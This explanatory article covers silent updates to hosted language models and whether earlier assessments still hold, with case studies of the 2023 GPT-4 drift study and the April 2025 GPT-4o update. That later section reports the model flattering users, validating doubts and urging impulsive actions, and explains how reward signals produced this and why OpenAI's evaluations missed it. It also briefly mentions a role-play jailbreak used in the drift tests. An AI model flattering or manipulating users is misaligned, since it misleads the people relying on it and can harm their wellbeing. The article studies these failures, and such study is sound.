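# Silent updates to hosted language models and whether earlier assessments still hold

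## What can change behind a model's name

A large language model is a program that continues text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its core is a set of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some people download a model's weights and run them on their own machines, but most use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They reach it in an app like ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive text. Each request goes to an endpoint, meaning one address and model name at one provider.

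The provider can change the system behind a model's name, and often has ordinary reasons to, such as using faster hardware, lowering costs or responding to a newly discovered way to misuse the model. But other people already rely on the earlier behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build applications on it, researchers expect to reproduce their experiments, and regulators check a system once and then assume that the API will keep serving the same model. A silent update is a change that affects the answers and that the provider has not told users about by the time it takes effect. Whether an older test result still holds after such an update depends on which part of the system changed.

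### From request to answer

Suppose a developer sends a question through an API. The order of steps varies between providers, but the work goes roughly like this. A safety filter, often a small model trained to spot dangerous requests, scans the text. A router decides which model will answer. The provider may place standing instructions of its own, the system prompt, before the user's words. The server then groups the request with others that have arrived at about the same moment, a batch, and runs the whole batch through the weights. For every token *i* in the model's vocabulary this yields a score *z*ᵢ, which the server converts into a probability:

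$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at zero the server always takes that token. Above zero, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Another filter may check the result before the user sees it. A coding assistant also has a harness, the program around the model that manages its memory, tools and settings and so determines what goes into each request.

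Eight parts of this arrangement can change separately:

- The weights. On 13 January 2026 OpenAI pointed the name gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, at a December 2025 version in place of the October one, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).
- The number format. Storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization) makes a model cheaper to run and can make it worse. Chauvin and colleagues warn that some providers might do this quietly, though they offer it as a possibility and not as a documented case.
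- The serving stack, which is the hardware, compilers and software that run the weights. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights had not changed.
- The sampling settings. Developers using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cannot choose their own temperature.
- The system prompt. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with modified instructions in three incidents in 2025, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recount.
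- The harness. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI changed a default in its service for building agents, so that the software now condenses the record of a long session in the background while work goes on.
- The safety filters. Some biology and cybersecurity requests go through an extra automated check, which can delay an answer or withhold it, as OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains.
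- The router. In OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, requests that look like suspicious cyber activity go to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, and the user sees a notice, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026).

Default settings need particular care because developers who never change them may not know they exist. One example is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. According to OpenAI's release entries, the default is "medium" on GPT-5, "none" on GPT-5.1 and "medium" again on GPT-5.5. If a developer compares these models using the same request and leaves reasoning effort unset, the comparison also includes two different levels of effort.

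The software and data around a model can matter enough that a provider sells the combination as a separate product. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare versions of several existing models under their own names, each with a harness made for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. More often, the model's name doesn't show such differences. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* notes that the safeguards in the API differ from those in Codex. A tester who has measured a refusal rate through the API would therefore have to measure Codex separately, even where both use the same weights.

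### Snapshots, aliases and products

A snapshot is a version that the provider presents as unchanging. It has a fixed identifier, often with a date in it. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version at any time. In OpenAI's list of model names, gpt-4o is an alias and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is a snapshot.

Snapshots carry the strongest promise of stability, but its strength depends on the provider's wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* is more exact. It promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, so "configuration" evidently excludes those three. Such changes occasionally produce minor differences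 in behaviour, and Anthropic tells developers who notice something odd on a previously stable identifier that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In 2025 Anthropic had written that models with the same snapshot date "do not change", which remains true of the weights but was too broad as a description of everything a customer receives.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. Before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put dates in its snapshot names and offered shorter aliases, so claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated version of that model. But claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, and Anthropic says reading these newer names as moving pointers is a common misconception. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists only gpt-6-astra under "snapshots and aliases", so developers have no dated version to choose.

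Providers move aliases to newer model snapshots. Anthropic used to move its aliases typically within a week of a new snapshot's release, according to its *Models overview*. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page says the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated". OpenAI has also changed the alias's definition. In June 2026 it defined chat-latest as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT. By August the definition was the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, and by October it also included business customers. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

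ChatGPT is the name of a consumer product, not of a particular model version. Which model a customer gets depends partly on what they pay. In March 2026, OpenAI gave Free and Go users GPT-5.4 mini through a menu feature called "Thinking", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Models can also be withdrawn from ChatGPT while the API stays the same, as OpenAI announced in May 2026 for o3 and GPT-4.5. Testers who use an app have little information about the model version to record. When Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried several Claude models through Anthropic's web interface, they found no fixed version identifier and had to log the visible model name and the time.

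Providers also retire snapshots, usually after a deprecation notice. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI gave six months' warning for four transcription models. Once a closed model's snapshot is retired, an outsider who doubts an old result can no longer repeat the test on the same version.

### Why identical requests get different answers

An answer can change even when none of the eight parts does. The most obvious reason is that tokens are sampled at random at any temperature above zero, so two runs can pick different tokens, and everything after that point may differ. OpenAI tells its API customers that outputs are "by their nature variable".

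Setting the temperature to zero should remove the variation, but on most hosted models it does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Running a language model involves a vast number of sums, and because computers store the numbers with a limited number of digits, the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

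The order in which a graphics chip (GPU) adds numbers can change with the size of the batch of requests it is processing. When there are few requests, some of the chip's cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and combines the parts afterwards, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control. A popular explanation is instead that the order varies because the cores finish unpredictably, but Thinking Machines show that this is not what happens. When they repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, every result matched to the last bit.

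The differences start out tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the firm's finding that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different completions, but only one after the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change responses significantly. The effect is worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought and alter benchmark accuracy.

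A changed answer does not prove that the model changed. Suppose a model passes a certain test nine times in ten. If the test is run once today and once tomorrow, the two results will disagree 18% of the time even if nothing has changed. Over 25 such tests, four or five would probably differ. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li found that code Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and they took this as a hint of a silent change in infrastructure. They may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation seems to explain the failure about as well. Telling the two explanations apart takes repeated queries and a statistical test. Some versions of the test use log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) instead of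 finished answers.

### What an assessment claims

An assessment is any test, audit, benchmark run or legal conformity check on which someone bases a claim about a system. The full claim is that a given configuration, tested with given inputs on a given date, had a given property. People usually shorten this to something like "Model M refuses dangerous requests", which omits whether the tester used the app or the API, which system prompt and filters were in place, what the settings were, and how many times each request ran.

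Applying the claim to a later date requires either the same configuration or a reason to think the change doesn't affect the property in question. Outsiders can rarely confirm that the configuration is the same, and whether a change matters depends on its details. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier, and recommended that customers who work with images rerun their evaluations. There is good reason to think that results from text-only tests still hold. Image benchmarks run during those three days probably scored the models too low. Safety tests with images are harder to interpret, because a model that misreads a harmful instruction in a picture may look safer than it is, and the fix could remove that accidental protection.

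Unchanged weights are only a partial reason to think earlier assessments still hold. If GPT-5.2 becomes faster but its weights stay the same, there is good reason to think it knows the same facts. There may still be small numerical differences, and earlier measurements of response time no longer hold. Laws that call for a new assessment after a significant change raise the same question of which changes matter for which properties.

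Assessing an update means asking what changed, whom the provider told and when, and which earlier result stopped applying. How much of this an outsider can answer depends on what the provider discloses. Outsiders can only guess about an unannounced change unless someone detects it. When a provider announces a change without explaining it, they learn little more than the date. On 24 November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had updated chat-latest but did not say how the new model differed from the old one, so a careful tester would have to rerun every test. A fully documented change names the affected part, the date and the likely effect. OpenAI gave these details for the September image fix, although it gave no figure for how far results had fallen. When it moved gpt-realtime-mini to a new snapshot in January, it also named the previous one, which was more useful still because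 customers could go back to it or test the two side by side.

A provider can document an update without giving good advice about old results. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers that "no action is required". That was reasonable advice for anyone with a working application, but image scores published in the eight days between the model's release and the fix might already have been out of date.

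A change that is undisclosed at first may be disclosed later. Chauvin and colleagues note that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Anthropic then published an account of the faults. Testers can use such an account to work out which results to discard, provided they recorded when they obtained each result and through which endpoint.

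## GPT-4 in March and June 2023: the first widely read study of drift

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, became convinced that it was getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. Peter Welinder, the company's vice-president for product, suggested that heavy users start to notice faults they had missed before, as The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March* recounts. The evidence was mostly anecdotal until July, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to a March and a June version of both GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5, and found that scores on some tasks had fallen sharply. Their paper drew public attention to drift, a change over time in how a system answers the same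 inputs. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in 2024, as Price (2024) noted in *Journal Article*.

### What OpenAI had announced

The study used dated snapshots, which for GPT-4 were gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gave developers two weeks' notice that the aliases gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, which it confusingly called "the stable model names", would move to the June snapshots on 27 June. Developers who needed more time could request the March snapshots by their dated names.

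The study shows how much an ordinary, announced update can change a model, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI secretly changed what a fixed name returned. Both snapshots were available at the same time, so the researchers did not have to catch the change as it happened. Press accounts obscured this; Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, for example, described tests run in March and again in June. The paper's abstract describes the "same" service as changing, which was true for a developer who called gpt-4 before and after 27 June, but not for one who called gpt-4-0314 throughout. Others later ran a different experiment, testing one fixed name on two dates.

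OpenAI disclosed the date of the update but only some of its effects. In its June post, the company advertised function calling (a way for the model to produce structured requests to other software) and models that developers could steer more easily. It did not mention shorter answers, extra formatting or a change in which questions the models would refuse.

### Eight tasks and two versions

The first draft covered four tasks and the final version, from October 2023, covered eight. The researchers left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to a low 0.1. Besides a main score for each task, they recorded the length of the answers and the mismatch, meaning how often the two versions gave different final answers to the same question. The final version of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives these results:

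| Task and main score | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions, accuracy) | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| How many happy numbers are in this range? (500 questions, accuracy) | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100, share answered) | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506, share answered) | 97.6% → 22.1% | up 2 points, to nearly all |
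| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches (exact match) | 1.2% → 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| Easy programming problems (50, code passes as delivered) | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| US medical licensing exam (accuracy) | 86.6% → 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467, exact match) | up 2 points | up 2 points |

A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

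The prompt in both mathematics tasks asked the model to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). When testing whether a number was prime, GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters per answer in March and 3.9 in June, roughly the length of "[No]". On happy numbers, the average fell from about 2,160 characters to 10. The researchers then asked the same questions without requesting steps, and the accuracy gap between the versions mostly closed. On primes, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. On happy numbers, the June version scored slightly higher, with 32.0% against 27.0%. Most of the fall in the table therefore occurred because the June version no longer wrote out its working when this prompt asked for it.

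Chen and colleagues suspected a more general decline in following instructions, and built a separate test for it. When they told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, the share of answers that complied fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. However, the June version did use the brackets, and the scoring counted its answers as failures because it capitalised the first letter. Other results are harder to explain by strict scoring. When told not to apologise or describe itself as an AI model, GPT-4 complied on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. The June version followed simple formatting instructions about as well as before when they were given one at a time, but its score fell by 24 points when one pair was combined.

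GPT-4's score on the Wikipedia task, by contrast, rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. For this task, GPT-4 worked inside LangChain, a software framework that requires the model's output in a particular form. In the paper's example, the March version found the right answer but put it in a form the software could not read, so the user got an error message. The paper suggests but doesn't establish that this was the usual problem. If it was, the rise in score largely reflects another change of format.

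The safety results moved in opposite directions for the two models. The researchers asked each model 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response themselves. GPT-4 answered 16 fewer questions in June than in March. GPT-3.5 answered six more, though chance could account for some of the rise. The researchers also put each question inside a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training, which asked the model to play an amoral chatbot. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times. Someone relying on a March safety test of GPT-4 would have overestimated how often the June version answered such questions. For GPT-3.5, a March test without the jailbreak might have led to a slight underestimate.

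### Capability and behaviour

The most influential criticism came within days. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that readers were confusing capability with behaviour. A model's capability is what it can do given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it actually does with a particular one. Chatbots, they wrote, acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Developers then shape behaviour through fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of further training that can bring capabilities out or suppress them. One should therefore expect behaviour to change often and capabilities to stay much the same. (This rule of thumb is weaker now, because developers give reasoning models a great deal of further training that adds real skill in mathematics and programming.)

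Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence in the paper that GPT-4 had lost capability. Their objections concerned the two tasks where the first draft had reported a decline.

In the programming test, Chen and colleagues had submitted each answer unedited to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The June version of GPT-4 had started to put three quotation marks before and after its code, probably because chat apps use them to display code neatly. The judge rejected any answer with these marks, even if the program inside worked. For the revision, the researchers removed the extra text and reran the tests. In the new results, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, and GPT-3.5's rose from 46% to 48%.

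After cleaning, GPT-4 solved nine more problems in June than in March, which only suggests an improvement because there were just 50 problems. The fall from 26 usable answers to 5 before cleaning is far too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues kept that result in the paper with good reason, since the prompt had asked for the code only and an application that runs the output directly would have broken. A person copying code out of a chat window would hardly have noticed. A March test of whether GPT-4 could solve easy problems therefore still gave a fair, perhaps slightly pessimistic, idea of the June version, but a March test of whether its output would run unedited was badly out of date.

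The other objection was that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so a model's score depended only on how often it answered "yes". In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, the figures that most news stories led with. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. For GPT-3.5 it was the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed between March and June.

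Neither side accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that Zaharia had confirmed this, and Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Logan Kilpatrick, who led OpenAI's work with developers, wrote publicly on 19 July that the team knew of the reported regressions and was looking into them. The next day OpenAI added a note to its June announcement, acknowledging that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" even though most of its metrics had improved. It also postponed retiring the March snapshots from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

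### Why the two sides still differ on primes

Chen and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and added 500 composite numbers to their test. The new results confirmed what Narayanan and Kapoor had found about the June version. That version got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the 500 primes, so it was answering "composite" almost regardless of the number. Its overall accuracy was 51.1%, close to the 50% it would have scored by answering "composite" every time.

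The March version's 84.0% is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues took it to show that the model had been reasonably good at the task and then got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same snapshot on composites and found that it nearly always got them wrong. Both findings can be correct, because the two groups chose their composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded every product with a factor below 30, so that no model could succeed by a shortcut such as checking the last digit.

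That makes a large difference. Of the roughly 16,900 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half are even and only about 900 have no factor below 30, so a random draw of 500 would contain around 27 numbers of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor used. A solver that labels a number composite if it ends in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise, would get every prime right and about 67% of randomly drawn composites. Its overall score would be about 84%, the same as GPT-4's in March.

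This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using the last digit, only that the revised test cannot distinguish a model that does from one that checks for larger factors. The transcripts give some evidence for each side. Chen and colleagues read the March version's working for eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. In one run for 19,997, which Narayanan and Kapoor cited as pretended reasoning, the model listed the primes it needed to check and stated that none of them divided the number, without showing the divisions. In another run it wrote out each division. The eighth case, 4,323, favours the critics. The model worked through the possible divisors and wrote "with a remainder" after every one. Chen and colleagues point out that this is wrong for 3, which goes in exactly 1,441 times. It is also wrong for 11, which goes in exactly 393 times. The model had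 found both quotients correctly but still reported a remainder, as if the phrase were part of a template rather than the result of a check.

The happy numbers task is better evidence that GPT-4 lost a real ability, at least under the prompt the researchers used. The answer is a count, so a model can't score well by defaulting to "yes" or "no". Writing out its steps raised the March version's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%, so it must have been doing much of the arithmetic. The June version mostly answered that there was one happy number in the range, and was right about a third of the time.

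The June version might have done the arithmetic if a differently worded prompt had got it to write the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor said in an October 2023 talk that slightly different prompts were enough to bring the capability out. The results are consistent with this, since the two versions performed about equally well when the prompt didn't ask for steps. But Chen and colleagues did not report trying other wordings on the happy numbers, so their data don't show whether a different prompt would have worked.

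Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that the distinction between lost capability and changed behaviour was less reassuring than it sounded for people who had built something on GPT-4. A workflow that depends on one carefully tuned prompt stops working in either case. If only the behaviour has changed, a new prompt may be enough to fix it. Otherwise the developer has to go back to the old snapshot, for as long as the provider keeps it running.

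### Answers that flip

GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A flip is a test item whose result differs between two versions. An average score can conceal many flips because those in one direction cancel those in the other.

The published figures are enough to put limits on how many answers went from right to wrong. Call that share *r*. Let *w* be the share that went from wrong to right, and *s* the share that moved from one wrong option to another. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points and 12.2% of answers changed, so

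$$r - w = 4.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r + w + s = 12.2.$$

If the June version corrected no mistakes, 4.2% of all the questions went from right to wrong. If no answer moved from one wrong option to another, 8.2% went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. The share that went from right to wrong is therefore between 4.2% and 8.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the June versions fixed old errors while making new ones. This is likely for GPT-4, but the figures are also consistent with its June version fixing none.

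GPT-3.5 is a more striking case because its accuracy on the exam fell by just 0.8 points while 27.9% of its answers changed, which can't be seen from the average alone. By the same reasoning, anything from 0.8% to about 14% of its answers could have gone from right to wrong.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of items the old version got right that the new version gets wrong. For GPT-4 on the medical exam, this works out at between 4.8% and 9.5%. Sheng and Lu themselves studied updates to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every update they chose had raised average accuracy, but each also made the model fail some items it had previously got right. On a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, depending on the model, and the new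 versions failed 17 to 40 of those. The old model's uncertainty about an item predicted these failures fairly well in multiple-choice tests but poorly in programming. In one example, the older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor named the howler monkey.

Earlier studies had found the same pattern in services other than chatbots. *Did the Model Change?*, by Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), tested commercial services that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. In 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, accuracy moved by more than one percentage point within a year. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five". To find such errors, the researchers recommended comparing confusion matrices, which show how often a system gives each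 possible answer for each correct one. *HAPI*, a follow-up by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), collected 1.76 million answers from such services and found shifts in more than 60% of 63 combinations. Amazon's sentiment service changed its classification of about 10% of film reviews, while its accuracy moved by only about one point. Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou worked on both papers, which helps to explain why their study of GPT-4 counted changed answers as well as average scores.

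Some changed answers are only run-to-run noise, however, and the study's one good check on this uses GPT-3.5's answers to opinion-poll questions. The model answered nearly all of them in both months, and 27% of its answers changed between the two versions. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. With about 1,500 questions, randomness alone would change about 40 to 105 answers, but roughly 400 changed, so most of the change must come from the update.

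*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls these two reruns the closest published counterpart to its own test of how much a model appears to change when it hasn't. It adds that neither the GPT-4 study nor others like it state how small a change their methods could detect. The reruns covered one model and one task. The medical exam had no such check, so some of GPT-4's 12.2% may be ordinary variation, and the calculation above counts every flip regardless of cause. The visual puzzles don't help estimate that variation, because the GPT-4 study reports them inconsistently. Its text says that more than 90% of outputs were identical, while a caption says that more than 60% changed.

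### Following an alias day by day

Starting on 5 March 2023, a group at Tsinghua University sent the alias gpt-3.5-turbo the same 1,000 questions three times a day and measured how much the wording of its answers overlapped with that of reference answers (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *ChatLog*). They also ran a larger set of standard benchmarks every month. The daily score stayed almost flat for weeks at a time, then changed abruptly. It averaged 0.282 until 23 March, 0.297 from 24 March and 0.246 from 28 June, one day after the date OpenAI had given for moving the alias.

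On the monthly benchmarks, most scores moved by less than a tenth from one month to the next. Between June and July, when the alias had moved to the new snapshot, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 78.0% to 73.4%. On the prime number questions, by contrast, GPT-3.5 gained almost 27 points from March to June. The apparent size of an update depends heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues wrote that they aimed to demonstrate substantial drift on simple tasks, and they did, but their figures don't measure how much change a typical user would have seen.

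The jump on 24 March is harder to explain. Tu and colleagues attribute it to a new version of the model, but OpenAI described its June release as "the first update to these models", so the March jump has no announced cause. OpenAI may have altered the serving stack or a default setting, or the researchers may have changed how they collected the answers. Daily testing dated the jump to a single day but could not identify its cause.

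## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter its users

Outsiders could date the jumps of 2023 but not explain them, whereas in 2025 OpenAI explained one of its updates in some detail, including the tests that the new version had passed, because the update had gone wrong in public. On 24 April 2025 the company began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the app's default model. CNN (2025) reported that users were soon sharing screenshots of its over-the-top praise. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), whose New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

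Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, meaning that the model tells users what they want to hear. Flattery is one form of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

By OpenAI's count, GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024, all under the same model name. When OpenAI announced one of them in August 2024, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet say exactly how the responses differed. Someone who tested GPT-4o through a paid ChatGPT account in October 2024 used a version that OpenAI went on to update three times before the April 2025 update.

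### From rollout to rollback

The dates come from OpenAI's account except where another source is named.

- Thursday 24 April: The rollout began.
- Friday 25 April: The rollout finished. OpenAI added an entry to its release notes, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- Saturday 26 April: OpenAI was monitoring early use. Altman had by now admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people), according to The Decoder (2025).
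- Sunday 27 April: OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- Monday 28 April: It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- Tuesday 29 April: Altman wrote that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI published a short first explanation.
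- Friday 2 May: OpenAI published its full account.

Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have talked to the old version, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again, all labelled GPT-4o. Because the rollout and the rollback were both gradual, even knowing the exact hour of a test wouldn't always be enough to tell which version produced the answer.

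The update was only partly silent. Some users received it on Thursday, before the release note appeared. From Friday on, readers of the notes could learn that GPT-4o had changed, but little about how. The entry mentioned better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". They could not have guessed from this that the model would agree with them more. In 2026 the entry still read exactly as BGR had quoted it on 28 April 2025, with no warning added, although a separate entry records the rollback. Sunday's change to the system prompt has no entry.

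### How training produced the flattery

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trains it further on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Schematically, the total reward for an answer *y* is

$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y),$$

where *r*ₖ(*y*) is the rating from signal *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that signal. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it. OpenAI has not published its formula, but it does say that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's behaviour.

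The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

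Changes that each look harmless can add up to this. To take invented numbers, suppose the existing signals put a frank answer 10 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 6 points with any one change and by 2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, and training starts to favour it.

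OpenAI called this an early assessment, and parts of it remain unclear. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company had apparently never used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way before. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's 29 April statement, describes such feedback as a normal part of its training, so the change may have been to give the feedback its own reward signal or more weight. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

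### What each check showed

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and most of the results were good.

The offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, programming, general usefulness and personality. OpenAI said the results "generally looked good", including those for behaviour. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI gives no separate safety results for this version, but a failure would have blocked the launch. It also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

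OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the company tested a handful of candidates this way and that the winner, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to come back every day. This was weak evidence of quality, because a flattering model would do well in both the training and the test. The training had just begun to reward answers that people gave a thumbs-up, and the test largely measured whether people liked the answers.

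Only the expert spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", gave a warning. Experienced staff talk with a new model at length in these sessions, and some of them thought that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. However, a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had seemed off to the team, and three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports. In either case, the people best placed to warn OpenAI had done so, and it launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

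None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that the model was not following the goals OpenAI had set for it.

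Repeating an old assessment after the April update would have missed the flattery, because a rerun can only reveal changes in what the original tests measured. OpenAI in effect repeated its own assessment, and the April version passed the usual checks. An outsider with a favourable report on the March version, based on similar tests of skill and misuse, could have rerun those tests on 26 April and concluded that the report still held. Researchers who compared two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 had recorded the length of its answers as well as their accuracy, so they caught that the answers had become shorter.

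Without the test, OpenAI also had no earlier score to compare with, and the version it restored, the March version known internally as GG, wasn't a reliable baseline. OpenAI described GG's answers as "more balanced", but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and programming.

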